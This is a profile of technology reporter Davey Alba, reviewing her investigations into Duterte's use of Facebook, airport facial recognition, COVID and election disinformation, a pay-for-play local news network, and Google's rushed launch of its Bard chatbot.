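# Davey Alba: a technology reporter's work on disinformation, Google and AI

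## From gadget reviews to Facebook in the Philippines, 2011 to 2019

Davey Alba is a technology reporter at Bloomberg News in New York, where she covers Google and the other largest technology companies. Before that she wrote about online disinformation for The New York Times, and about facial recognition and Facebook for BuzzFeed News. Her best-known story, published in September 2018, describes how Rodrigo Duterte and his supporters used Facebook to win him the Philippine presidency, and then to defend a "war on drugs" that killed thousands of people.

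Alba grew up in Manila and finished a degree at De La Salle University in 2009. She moved to the United States in 2010, according to the New York Times hiring announcement that Roush reported in *NY Times hires BuzzFeed's Alba to cover tech* (2019), though at least one published biography gives 2011. *Women in STEM* (2020), a profile in De La Salle's student newspaper, The LaSallian, says she interned at the gadget site Gizmodo and checked facts at Wired before taking a master's in science journalism at Columbia University in 2013. She then edited and wrote for Popular Mechanics. Her website lists Wired stories from January 2015 and BuzzFeed News stories from October 2017. The Times hired her in July 2019, and she moved to Bloomberg in May 2022, as Roush reported in *Bloomberg hires Alba from NY Times to cover Google, Big Tech* (2022).

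### From products to people

Technology reporters in the early 2010s wrote mostly about consumer products. Alba told The LaSallian that she had meant to leave the subject when she went to Columbia, but that reading there about the unseen power of technology in everyday systems brought her back. In a 2019 profile that Roush quoted in *NY Times' Alba* (2019), she said that a few years into her career, technology reporting shifted from gadgets to stories about how technology affects real people. She said technology had "infiltrated the systems that run our world" and that those systems deserved questioning.

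The list of stories on Alba's website loosely fits that account. In September 2015 she explained to Wired's readers who owned the viral video of a rat with a slice of pizza. In March 2016 she wrote about a Microsoft chatbot under the headline *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk*, and in April 2017 she published *The Hidden Laborers Training AI to Keep Ads Off Hateful YouTube Videos*. Both headlines put people at the centre of a story about AI, users in the first and hidden workers in the second.

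Her later work depends on the distinction between misinformation and disinformation, which people often treat as the same thing. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose. In March 2016 a Duterte campaign page posted an invented endorsement from Pope Francis. Whoever made it up was spreading disinformation, while a supporter who believed it and passed it on was spreading misinformation. A post alone seldom shows what the person behind it knew, so a reporter who wants to establish intent needs documents or people willing to talk.

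Alba's personal views are easier to find in her interviews and posts than in her articles. News reporters by convention attribute judgments to the people they interview and leave out their own opinions. Magazine-style features loosen the rule, and the Duterte story contains sweeping assertions not attributed to anyone, but even those are edited text that a news organisation stands behind. In a 2020 interview with the Committee to Protect Journalists, *NY Times reporter Davey Alba on covering COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, she said that newsrooms "want it both ways" because they like reporters with a strong public personality but dislike the controversy that follows.

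### The Duterte investigation

Alba's investigation of Facebook in the Philippines grew out of trips home. She told CPJ that people she knew there seemed addicted to Facebook and were taking their news from it "in a really alarming way". She had also heard rumours of troll farms, groups paid to post praise for a politician and heap abuse on critics. BuzzFeed News published the investigation as *How Duterte Used Facebook To Fuel the Philippine Drug War*.

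Her explanation begins with "Free Facebook", which the company launched in the Philippines in 2013 with a local mobile carrier. The carrier's customers could use Facebook and a few basic services without paying for data, but visiting a newspaper's website still used data, which was expensive for most people. Facebook had 29 million Filipino users in 2012 and 69 million in 2018, about two-thirds of the population. The remaining third had no internet access, so virtually everyone who was online had an account.

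People who saw a doubtful claim in the free feed therefore had to pay to check it elsewhere. The false material was also mostly posted on Facebook itself, as pictures, live videos and plain posts, which made it easier to share and harder to police. American fake news sites, by contrast, tried to draw readers to their own pages. Clarissa David, who studies political communication at the University of the Philippines, told Alba that false news did not have to displace an older habit. Newspapers were expensive and mostly in English, and many people had gone from no news to whatever Facebook's software ranked highest.

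Duterte, mayor of the southern city of Davao for three decades, announced his run for president in November 2015. Pompee La Viña and Nic Gabunada each told Alba that he had been the campaign's social media director. La Viña shared a strategy document in which he proposed to win by stirring anger above all, then hope and pride. He wrote that because money was short, the campaign should stage "a series of dramatic events", each more emotional than the last. Duterte told one rally that he would dump the bodies of drug dealers in Manila Bay to fatten the fish, and La Viña boasted that the remark spread without paid promotion.

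Volunteers spread the campaign's messages. Gabunada said the campaign had realised that fans would pass on coordinated messages because posting incurred no data charges. La Viña said the campaign could not dictate what millions of supporters wrote, but "we were able to herd them". Both men insisted they had bought no Facebook advertisements and only occasionally paid to boost a post. Alba also mentioned allegations that the campaign had paid social media workers, which would mean the support was less spontaneous than the two men described. She argued that Facebook's ranking software often favoured Duterte because posts about him drew comments and shares. Facebook disputed this and said every user's feed is different.

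A former Facebook employee, whom Alba did not name, told her that a company team went to the Philippines in early 2016 to work with the campaigns of Duterte and the other candidates. Facebook replied that it had trained campaigns in account security and its own policies, and that it gave no party preferential treatment. Duterte won in May with 38% of the vote, 15 points ahead of his nearest rival.

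Some of Duterte's loudest online supporters then took government jobs. Mocha Uson, a pop singer with 5.7 million followers, became an assistant secretary in the presidential communications office. RJ Nieto, who writes as Thinking Pinoy, took a consultancy at the Department of Foreign Affairs in July 2017 and left in October, after the Senate called him to a hearing on fake news. Sass Sasot, a transgender rights activist turned pro-Duterte commentator, got a column in the Manila Times. Sasot told Alba that the three shared a chat group where they discussed issues they wanted people to notice, and that she and Nieto offered to help Uson announce government projects. She added that they were "largely independent" and under no obligation to post.

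In January 2017, before Uson took office, the three had promoted "leaked" emails as proof that the vice president, Leni Robredo, was plotting against Duterte. The emails came from a public Yahoo group where Filipinos abroad discussed their support for Robredo. Duterte's communications secretary, newspapers and television stations repeated the claim anyway.

Alba traced the consequences mainly through two women. In August 2016, sexual images from a pornographic website were passed off as pictures of Leila de Lima, a senator and fierce critic of the drug war. Duterte said they were stills from a sex tape of her with her driver, whom he accused of collecting bribes for her. Made-up reports followed that she had danced for a convict and bought a $6 million mansion in New York with public money. Six months after the images appeared, the authorities arrested her on drug charges, which she denied,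 and she was still in jail when the story was published. Facebook told Alba that it had removed the images and eventually blocked links to the made-up reports, but it didn't block the links until after the arrest. Martin Andanar, Duterte's communications secretary, said the president had probably meant "another video".

Jover Laurio, a law student, posted a list of reasons for not supporting Duterte, and about 28,000 people shared it. Death threats followed. Laurio moved to an anonymous page, Pinoy Ako Blog, and opponents organised mass complaints that got it suspended for weeks at a time. When she appealed to Facebook executives, the company sent her the same form email four times, saying it had lifted an "automated" restriction. In September 2017 Nieto and Sasot campaigned to expose the blog's author, and Laurio eventually named herself. At worst, she got 20 to 30 abusive messages a day,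 and she moved to a safe house. She sued Nieto and Sasot for publishing personal information about her. Sasot told Alba that she had sued Laurio for libel first. Nieto did not answer questions about the case. Andanar replied that the harassment went "both ways" and that Duterte's critics were just as vicious.

Facebook responded to a detailed list of questions by saying it had been "too idealistic" about the connections it made possible and had not thought hard enough about abuse. It cited its fact-checking partnerships, which it had started in the Philippines in April 2018, and more staff for content moderation, the work of removing, limiting or labelling what users post. David thought the partnerships pushed the company's job onto local journalists and academics.

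### What the evidence can bear

The strategy document is probably the strongest piece of evidence, because it records what the campaign intended without relying on its managers' later accounts. The interviews with La Viña, Gabunada, Nieto and Sasot add admissions from people with no reason to help a critical story. BuzzFeed News also reviewed the threats Laurio had received, and de Lima wrote to Alba from detention.

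In March 2018 Alba spent a night with the "Night Shift", a group of journalists who wait at Manila's main police station from 10 p.m. and race to reach each killing before the investigators. The only call that night came from the family of Aldrinne Pineda, aged 13, whom a police officer had shot near his home a week earlier. Alba went to the wake. Her account of it documents the harm the drug war did to people but does not link the boy's death to anything on Facebook.

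Alba's story established that Duterte's campaign used Facebook deliberately and at great scale, that his allies spread falsehoods on it, and that the company reacted late. Her title goes further, saying that Duterte used the platform to "fuel" the drug war, and she called Facebook "a key engine" of the anger that carried him to office. Nobody in the story measured how many votes this moved. In April 2016 Facebook had named Duterte the "undisputed king of Facebook conversations", but that reflected how much people discussed him, and people also discuss candidates they loathe. La Viña and Gabunada, who claim the same job, both benefit if people believe clever strategy won the election. A large share of Filipinos had no internet access in 2016, so Facebook could reach them only indirectly. Duterte also had a long record as mayor and a simple promise to end crime, and he might have won with a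 much weaker online operation. Researchers could better estimate Facebook's effect by comparing places that came online early and late, or by following the same voters through a campaign.

Facebook's link to the killings is even more indirect. Police and gunmen killed people, and Facebook would have mattered mainly by helping the public to excuse the killings or by silencing those who objected. Alba reported an example of such an excuse. Sasot and Nieto suggested that a Mexican drug cartel was responsible after photographs circulated of a body wrapped in packaging tape, with a note beside it that named Duterte. Thousands of comments praised or discussed the theory. The cases of De Lima and Laurio are evidence of the silencing. These examples make the argument plausible, but they do not show that fewer people would have died without Facebook.

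Bloomberg Businessweek had already reported much of this in December 2017. *What Happens When the Government Uses Facebook as a Weapon?* described Facebook's training session for Duterte's staff in a Manila hotel, the volunteers who spread each day's messages through real and fake accounts, and the attacks on de Lima. It centred on Maria Ressa, the head of the news site Rappler, who wrote about online propaganda and then received as many as 90 hateful messages an hour. Alba, who also interviewed Ressa, added the two strategists, their document, the influencers' own account of how they worked together, and Laurio's ordeal.

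### Harassment and awards

After the story was published, Alba faced what she later called her "first exposure to organized harassment". Some readers took her for a Filipino-American and accused her of misunderstanding the country. In the CPJ interview, she answered that she had done the best job she could, having grown up in the Philippines, where most of her childhood friends still lived. That is a fair reply to the charge that she was an outsider, but it leaves open whether the story gives Facebook too much weight compared with ordinary Philippine politics. She locked down her accounts and closed her direct messages, but she faced a second, larger campaign in 2020.

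Wallace House's *2019 Livingston Winners Announced* (2019) names Alba as the winner for international reporting in the Livingston Awards, which give $10,000 to journalists under 35. The judge Ken Auletta praised her for showing how subsidised access had made Facebook the Philippines' main source of news. He also said that a corrupt government had used false news to punish opponents, "sometimes with death", which links false news to deaths more directly than her evidence does. The Newhouse School's *Past Winners* lists her as the winner of a 2019 Mirror Award, a prize for reporting on the media, for the best story on journalism in peril.

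Duterte was arrested on an International Criminal Court warrant on 11 March 2025 and went on trial for crimes against humanity in The Hague on 30 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC* (2026). He denies the charges. Reuters' *After Duterte's arrest, Philippine drug war victims face abuse and online falsehoods* describes the abuse and false claims that victims' relatives faced online after the arrest. They faced them again around the pre-trial hearings of February 2026, when about 30% of the drug-war posts in one Facebook sample cast doubt on victims, according to a Rappler report that MEXC reposted as *As Duterte faces ICC, supporters discredit drug war victims* (2026).

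### Face scans at the airport

Alba's other major subject at BuzzFeed News was facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored images. In 2018 she wrote about Amazon's facial recognition software and its use in Orlando. In March 2019, BuzzFeed News published her article *The US Government Will Be Scanning Your Face At 20 Top Airports, Documents Show*. She worked from 346 pages of government records that a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had obtained through a freedom of information request. EPIC was a critic of the programme, which its own notice, EPIC's *Buzzfeed* (2019), calls "deeply flawed", but the records came from the government.

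The documents set out a plan by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to scan passengers on 16,300 flights a week in as little as two years. The plan covered more than 100 million travellers. An executive order by President Trump had set a 2021 deadline for the top 20 airports. At the gate, a camera photographs each passenger, and software compares the picture with a gallery of stored ones. JetBlue told Alba that its gallery for a flight held no more than 200 people, which makes finding a match far easier than searching a national database.

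Government auditors studied the system between August and December 2017 and found that CBP could confirm the identities of only 85% of the passengers it processed, and had particular trouble with Mexican and Canadian citizens. A CBP spokesperson told Alba that the rate had since risen to 98.6%. At that rate, the system would still fail to confirm the identities of about 1.4 million out of every 100 million travellers.

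The higher figure is also of little use by itself, because operators can choose how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. A looser setting confirms more passengers but also lets through more impostors. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law pointed out that at a setting of zero, everybody would match and the confirmation rate would be 100%. A JetBlue executive said CBP aimed to keep false matches at or below 0.1%, but CBP did not give Alba a measured false-match rate along with its 98.6% figure.

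Airlines' use of the pictures was another weak point. CBP's 2017 agreement with its airline partners did not rule out any "future business agreements or commercial opportunities", which seemed to leave airlines free to sell or reuse the pictures. CBP introduced limits only around December 2018. By the time of the story, it required partners to delete photographs after sending them on and to accept audits, but it would not say whether the rule covered pictures they already held. Delta said its cameras could not save images.

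CBP said it was "solving a security challenge by adding a convenience for travelers". It said it had published privacy assessments and consulted privacy groups, that US citizens could decline the scan, and that officers using the technology had caught five impostors at airports and 64 at land borders. Auditors who watched 12 flights counted only 16 people who declined. Advocates who had attended CBP's two meetings with privacy groups told Alba that officials had informed them of the plan but had not involved them in it. CBP also pointed to briefings it had given to a privacy advisory committee at its parent department. EPIC's Jeramie Scott argued that the committee's review could not replace the public comments that federal law requires agencies to seek when they make changes that substantively affect the public.

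The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, has since issued a formal rule. It took effect on 26 December 2025 and lets CBP photograph all noncitizens as they enter and leave the country, including the children under 14 and adults over 79 whom the early airport trials left out. US citizens may still decline to be photographed.

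## The New York Times disinformation beat, 2019 to 2022

In an announcement that Roush published, The New York Times said on 19 July 2019 that it had hired Alba to cover "disinformation and all of its tentacles". She started in August. She had written about AI at BuzzFeed News as part of a wider beat on technology's intrusion into people's lives, but at the Times she was assigned only to disinformation. The pandemic came to dominate her coverage within a year.

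### Filling an information void

Alba's first coronavirus story appeared on 8 March 2020. Two months later she described to the Committee to Protect Journalists how falsehoods about the virus had developed. She said the first to act were opportunists, who ran phishing campaigns, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, or registered web addresses that mentioned the coronavirus. They exploited what she called an information void. The public wanted answers that nobody yet had, so people who were selling cures or opposed vaccines could supply their own.

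Joan Donovan, then director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, appeared with Alba in *Big Tech Can't Stop The Lies* (2020), on the radio programme Science Friday, and explained why the void drew so many of them. Nobody had searched for "COVID-19" before 2020. Then many people suddenly began typing the same few words, and scammers and hoaxers went where the attention was.

Established conspiracy groups then fitted the virus into their existing stories. Followers of QAnon, who believe that a "deep state" secretly controls politics and the economy, presented the pandemic as another attempt by global elites to control the population and undermine President Trump. Bill Gates was an easy suspect because of his past work on vaccines. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, needed a security team after a widely shared false story about him led to death threats.

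This account is based on what Alba saw as a reporter and doesn't count how much material came from each group. It suggests that correcting one claim at a time achieved little because a believer could give up a detail about the virus and still blame the same villain. Alba was still covering the subject in April 2022, when she wrote *The Latest Covid Misinformation Star Says He Invented the Vaccines*, about the scientist Robert Malone.

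### The ultraviolet video

The dispute for which her critics know her best began when Aytu BioScience (2020), a small Colorado drug company, announced on 20 April 2020 that it had licensed a device called Healight from Cedars-Sinai, a non-profit hospital group in Los Angeles. A catheter fitted with LEDs would go down a patient's breathing tube and shine ultraviolet A, the weakest kind of ultraviolet light, inside the airway. Aytu promoted the device with an animated video.

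Three days later, at a White House briefing, an official described how sunlight affects the virus. Trump then asked whether doctors could bring light inside the body, and whether disinfectant might work by injection. Funke (2020) reviewed the transcript in *In Context* and found that Trump had asked his officials questions but had not told people to inject themselves with bleach. The next day, Trump said he had been sarcastic.

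His supporters repeatedly posted the Aytu video in replies as evidence for the idea. Alba and her colleague Sheera Frenkel were reporting on how the platforms were handling the remarks, and Alba asked her contacts at several social networks whether the video broke their rules on coronavirus misinformation. On 24 April she tweeted that she had contacted YouTube about it and that YouTube had just removed it for violating its guidelines. A YouTube spokesperson later said in Bloomberg's *Colorado Firm Sees Opportunity in Trump’s Criticized UV Idea* that the video promoted unsubstantiated treatments. Twitter also took down one of Aytu's accounts, then restored it and blamed a spam filter.

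The Times published Alba and Frenkel's story on 30 April as *Trump's Disinfectant Talk Trips Up Sites' Vows Against Misinformation*. The platforms' decisions were hard to reconcile. Twitter left up clips of Trump's remarks because it took them as a wish for a treatment rather than an instruction, according to The Star's *Twitter allows Trump Covid-19 disinfectant videos, blocks ‘#InjectDisinfectant’* (2020). YouTube removed a company's video about a device that a hospital was developing.

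Conservative sites had by then accused Alba of censorship. RedState's *NYT Reporter Flags Video to YouTube* (2020) argued that she had tried to shut down a description of a possible therapy because it might support what Trump had said. Aytu's chief executive, Josh Disbrow, accused the platforms of censorship and complained that politics left no room for science.

The critics had a serious case, because the video YouTube removed was about real medical research. Cedars-Sinai confirmed in a statement that its researchers were developing the technology, had filed for patents and hoped to use it soon on critically ill COVID-19 patients. Work on it had begun in 2016, according to i24NEWS's *YouTube removes video on possible coronavirus treatment based on UV rays*. A laboratory study published in July 2020, *Ultraviolet A light effectively reduces bacteria and viruses including coronavirus*, called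 for clinical trials. Cedars-Sinai then tried the light on ventilated patients, and HospiMedica's *Endotracheal UVA Light Treatment Significantly Reduces SARS-CoV-2 Viral Load* (2021) reported less virus and better clinical scores. These first results in patients were in line with the company's hopes, and they illustrate the risk that a platform deleting medical claims for lack of evidence will sometimes delete one that turns out to be right.

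But the hospital said in the same statement that the technology had "not been tested or used on patients". Aytu claimed in its video to have "proven in the lab" that the light killed the coronavirus, before it had published any peer-reviewed data. Richard Parsons, a toxicologist at King's College London, called the treatment "quack medicine" and told Bloomberg that it was more likely to damage lung cells than to kill the virus. The later trial was a pilot study of five patients, all of whom were to receive the light, according to the trial record carried by the Reagan-Udall Foundation. Without an untreated group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

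In April 2020, the device was being studied but was unsubstantiated as a treatment. Viewers would have learned more from a label giving the hospital's own caveat than from the deletion. The deletion also did not keep the video offline, since RedState noted that people had already downloaded it and that Aytu had a copy on its own site.

### What a question to a platform does

Alba told CPJ that she could only ask for a post to be taken down, and that the companies "make their own decisions". RedState wrote that she had "flagged" the video, which suggests she used the button for reporting posts. In her tweet, Alba said only that she had contacted YouTube, which doesn't show that she asked for the video's removal.

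She is right about who decides, but a question from The New York Times carries more weight than one from most people. Platforms host far more than their staff can review, so a post that breaks the rules may stay up until somebody points to it. A press inquiry brings the post to people with authority to act on it, who know that their answer may be published and that they may have to defend leaving the post up. The reporter also chooses which posts get this attention. YouTube would probably not have reviewed the Aytu video that day if Alba had not asked about it, and in that limited sense her critics were right that she caused its removal.

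Reuters had a similar experience the same week. Its reporters asked YouTube about a video of Trump's briefing, a parody of it, and a video arguing that Trump was "hardly wrong" about light and injected disinfectant. YouTube removed the third, according to The Jakarta Post's *Twitter allows Trump COVID-19 disinfectant videos, blocks #InjectDisinfectant* (2020), which mentioned no action against the other two. So a reporter's question can lead to a deletion, but does not always.

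Reporters can't reasonably stop asking, because a story about a company's rules has to include the company's explanation of them. But they can at least tell readers when a removal followed their question. Reuters did so, and so did Alba, whose tweet on the day of the removal became the critics' main evidence.

### The 2020 harassment

The abuse came in two waves, one after her tweets and another when the story appeared. It reached her by email, on Instagram and through her website. Much of it attacked her as an immigrant and a woman, and many messages told her to go back to the Philippines. She noticed that most of the articles about her, including NewsBusters' *YouTube REMOVES Video on Potential COVID-19 Treatment*, called her "he", although the tweets they reproduced had her picture beside them. Alba saw this as a sign that people take only male reporters seriously, but it may also have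 been carelessness about an unfamiliar first name.

She had already tightened her accounts after the Duterte story, including by making her Facebook profile private and temporarily deleting her cover photo, which strangers can see even on a locked account. In 2020 she began by blocking abusive users on Twitter, but some opened new accounts to accuse her of refusing to hear other views, so she switched to muting them. Muted users aren't notified, so they have nothing to complain about, but they can still post abuse for others to read.

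This episode led Alba to complain that newsrooms want strong personalities without the controversy. She told CPJ that reporters now have to give away some personal information to have a career in journalism, and that they end up in the most vulnerable position. She advised young journalists to think about everything they post. That advice leaves most of the responsibility with the reporter, and she did not say in the interview what employers should do.

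### A network built to look local

In October 2020 Alba and Jack Nicas published *As Local News Dies, a Pay-for-Play Network Rises in Its Place*, about websites with names like the Des Moines Sun and the Ann Arbor Times. The investigation took a year. According to Business Insider's *A network of 1,300 websites, newspapers trying to fill the void* (2020), the two reporters interviewed more than 30 people, including current and former employees and clients, and reviewed thousands of internal emails and the editing history in the network's publishing software.

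They found nearly 1,300 sites across all 50 states, more than twice the number owned by Gannett, the largest US newspaper chain. Brian Timpone, a former television reporter, ran most of the operation. Freelancers earned $3 to $36 a job and usually received instructions on what to write and whom to interview. Clients wrote some of those instructions, sometimes for articles about themselves. One client, a conservative group called the Illinois Opportunity Project, ordered dozens of pieces about the state's Republicans and paid Timpone's companies $440,000, according to its tax records. The Illinois sites carried a small notice that advocacy groups helped fund them, but nearly all the sites in other states did not.

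The Lansing State Journal had reported on the network's Michigan sites in October 2019, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* soon documented hundreds more. Alba and Nicas later added an inside account of how clients ordered coverage and what some of them paid.

Ben Ashkar, an executive at a company that managed some of the sites, dismissed the pay-for-play charge, according to InfluenceWatch's profile *Metric Media*, which attributes much of the criticism to left-leaning activists. The Times did report in its story that groups tied to both parties funded partisan local sites. The New Republic compared the network with a liberal counterpart, Courier Newsroom, which then had eight sites.

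It is doubtful how much any of this influenced readers. One of the network's articles, which attacked a man Kyle Rittenhouse had killed in Kenosha, Wisconsin, got 22,000 shares on Facebook, but that was far from typical. For *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, Cordeiro collected 7,510 Facebook posts by the network's pages from 2017 to 2024 and found that most drew a handful of likes and perhaps a share or two, but did not measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind. Clients still paid the network more than $14 million in 2021 and 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024).

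The story also broadened the idea of disinformation. Many of the articles were accurate, and software wrote a large share of them from public data. The political ones misled readers about who had ordered them, which ordinary fact-checking would not catch.

### False claims about the 2020 election

Alba spent much of autumn 2020 debunking claims about the presidential vote. On Science Friday on 20 November, she listed claims that officials had mysteriously found or lost ballots, that vote tallies had changed, that dead people had voted, and that people had stolen votes by using women's maiden names. Many of the claims concerned postal ballots, which far more people used than in earlier elections.

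She said the posts looked much like those of 2016, but the platforms had become better at removing foreign disinformation, because technical signals can show that a post comes from abroad. They were less willing to remove false claims by Americans, many of whom believed what they were spreading. Alba also described a group of influencers with a record of spreading false claims, who picked up each other's posts and hashtags and had built large audiences over several years.

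Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told senators that week that the company's systems "performed well" and that it had taken down more than 100 networks of bad actors. Twitter had marked more than 300,000 election tweets as disputed. Alba called such measures "baby steps" and pointed out that nobody knew whether the labels slowed the spread of a false claim. The number of labels measures the platform's effort, but to learn their effect a researcher would have to compare similar posts with and without them.

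Alba worried that regulation could give the government too much control over speech, and she wanted a community effort that included better media literacy. Donovan thought researchers had spent long enough demonstrating the harm and that rules should now address misinformation at the scale on which platforms spread it.

None of the Times articles listed in Wikipedia's *Davey Alba* is about Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020. The list is incomplete, so Alba may have written about the dismissal, but the list gives no reason to credit her with breaking the story.

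In September 2021 she interviewed Maryana Iskander, the incoming chief executive of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates Wikipedia, about preventing misinformation. The headline quoted Iskander as saying "Neutrality requires understanding". Volunteers settle most disputes over what Wikipedia's articles say, so the site comes closer than Facebook or YouTube to the community effort that Alba had called for.

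### Heroes of uncertain existence

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made Alba's work on disinformation harder, because many of the doubtful stories came from the side that most of her readers supported. Alba and Thompson (2022) examined two of these stories in *Fact and Mythmaking Blend in Ukraine’s Information War*. The first was about the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fighter pilot who had supposedly shot down several Russian jets alone. Ukraine's official Twitter account posted a video of the pilot that included footage from a flight simulator. In the second, 13 border guards on Snake Island were reportedly killed after swearing at Russian forces who demanded their surrender. President Zelensky promised to honour them as heroes. Days later, Ukrainian officials confirmed that the guards were alive and being held by Russia.

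The pilot's video received more than 9.3 million views on Twitter alone, according to 何's Taiwan FactCheck Center article *【烏俄戰事】烏克蘭全民動員的抗俄資訊戰*, which drew on the Times story. Twitter labelled some copies as out of context but did not label the Ukrainian government's post. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said the platforms had chosen a side. Alba stressed that Ukraine's stories differed from Russia's, which were baseless and served to justify the war.

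The journalist Glenn Greenwald objected to the story's "playful, borderline-admiring tone". He complained that American news organisations had spent five years treating disinformation as a grave threat that required censorship. The story did not hide the falsehoods, since it reported both the simulator footage and the guards' survival. Greenwald's point about consistency is stronger. Alba's contrast with Russia is a good reason to judge the two campaigns differently, but whether a particular video is disinformation depends on whether the people who posted it knew it was false. NYU Tandon's *In Ukraine's information war, a blend of fact and fiction* quotes Laura Edelson, a researcher at New York University, as saying that false information was "making its way in" to Ukraine's story, which leaves open whether anyone in Kyiv had put it there on purpose.

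## Inside Google's rush to release AI, 2022 to 2024

Bloomberg announced in March 2022 that it had hired Alba to cover Google and other large technology companies, and she started in May. In the announcement, which Roush published, her new team leader, Sarah Frier, wrote that Alba wanted to keep exploring these companies' influence on "the health of our political and cultural discourse". At the Times, Alba had mostly covered what people posted on platforms and how the platforms responded. Now she needed Google employees to tell her how the company made its decisions.

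In November 2022, six months after she arrived, Google's rival OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model is software that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It answers a question by repeatedly adding a likely continuation to its reply. It can write fluently about almost anything this way, but what it writes can be false. Large language models are one kind of generative AI, which produces text, images or other media in response to a request.

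Google had done much of the research behind these models but had not yet put one into a public product. ChatGPT alarmed the company because people could ask it things they would otherwise have searched for on Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results. In March 2023 Alba and her colleague Julia Love reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had become more involved in the effort to catch up, according to the summary in NDTV's *Davey Alba And Julia Love*.

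### How Google came to launch Bard

Google opened Bard, its first public AI chatbot, to users in March 2023 and later renamed it Gemini. A month after the launch, Love and Alba published an investigation that also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Their evidence came from 18 current and former Google workers and from internal documents, including screenshots of staff discussions.

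More than a dozen of these people described the loss of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team together, as a turning point. Love and Alba wrote that Google pushed the two out over a dispute about fairness in the company's AI research, Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021.

Google's account was different. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff that a paper Gebru had co-written on the risks of large language models ignored relevant research, and that Google had accepted her resignation after declining the conditions she set for staying. Gebru said Google had fired her. Google said it dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct and security rules, including by moving confidential documents out of the company. Love and Alba left Google's explanations for both departures out of the story, which made the departures look less contested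 than they were. The disagreements also went beyond the paper: in the months before Gebru left, her group had a long conflict with Google's sister company Waymo over a plan to study whether its self-driving system detected pedestrians of all skin tones, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

In 2021 Google put its responsible AI staff under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, who pledged to double the size of the ethics team. Some of the staff said little improved. One former employee told the reporters that managers discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this affected the employee's performance review.

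ChatGPT then led Google to accept more risk. In December 2022 senior leaders declared a "code red". Employees said the leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. The New York Times reported in January on a company presentation with similar plans, including a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a promise to "recalibrate" the level of risk.

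Also in December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. Google scored each product in several categories to judge whether it was ready for release. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that other categories might not need a perfect score. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. The remark shows that Gennai, who was in charge of the reviews, was preparing her staff to accept a lower standard. It doesn't mean that one answer in five would be biased, because Love and Alba did not explain how Google calculated the scores.

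The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, in the January layoffs, which cut about 12,000 jobs across Google and Alphabet. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Among other staff who tested it before the launch, one wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death.

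In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told the reporters that she overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an "experiment".

Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the expanded list to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it.

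### Which products had to pass an ethics review

Ethics reviews of Google's products and features were almost entirely voluntary, two employees said, so a project might get no review unless the people building it asked for one. Research papers were an exception, as was Google Cloud, which reviewed its customer deals and its own products before release. Gennai's team also had to review AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics, identity features and children.

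A former employee gave Fox Business a similar description after Google's Gemini chatbot ran into trouble in 2024. In *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, the former employee said that reviewers could ask a product team to run tests and the team could refuse. The two accounts support each other, but Fox Business did not name its source, who may have been one of the people Love and Alba had interviewed.

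### What the employees could establish

The strongest part of the investigation is the documents, which show what staff wrote about Bard before the launch, when nobody knew how the public would receive it. Gennai also confirmed the central event in her reply, accepting that reviewers had listed risks and that senior leaders launched anyway. She and the unnamed sources disagree about her part in it. Settling that would require comparing the evaluation her team wrote with the version she sent on.

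The named critics can say less about the launch itself. Mitchell had left two years earlier, and Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who said AI ethics had "taken a back seat", had left before her. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist who resigned in February 2023, was there during the code red, but his complaint was that Google had questioned his using its name on a paper about the limits of privacy in large models. The account of that winter therefore comes mainly from anonymous sources. They had good reason not to be named, since they could have lost their jobs, but readers can't check what each of them saw or whether they had quarrelled with their managers.

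Eighteen people are also a tiny share of Google's staff, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. These accounts can establish that particular meetings and messages took place, but not how most employees felt. Similarly, the quotes from Bard's testers show that the chatbot sometimes gave dangerous answers, but not how often or whether ChatGPT did better. Love and Alba did not report that anyone was harmed by following Bard's advice.

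They did include people who disagreed. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, but they offered no measurements either. Others believed the public should get new technology early because feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Another former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers had struggled to get access to the company's best models and sometimes tried out ideas on other companies' models instead.

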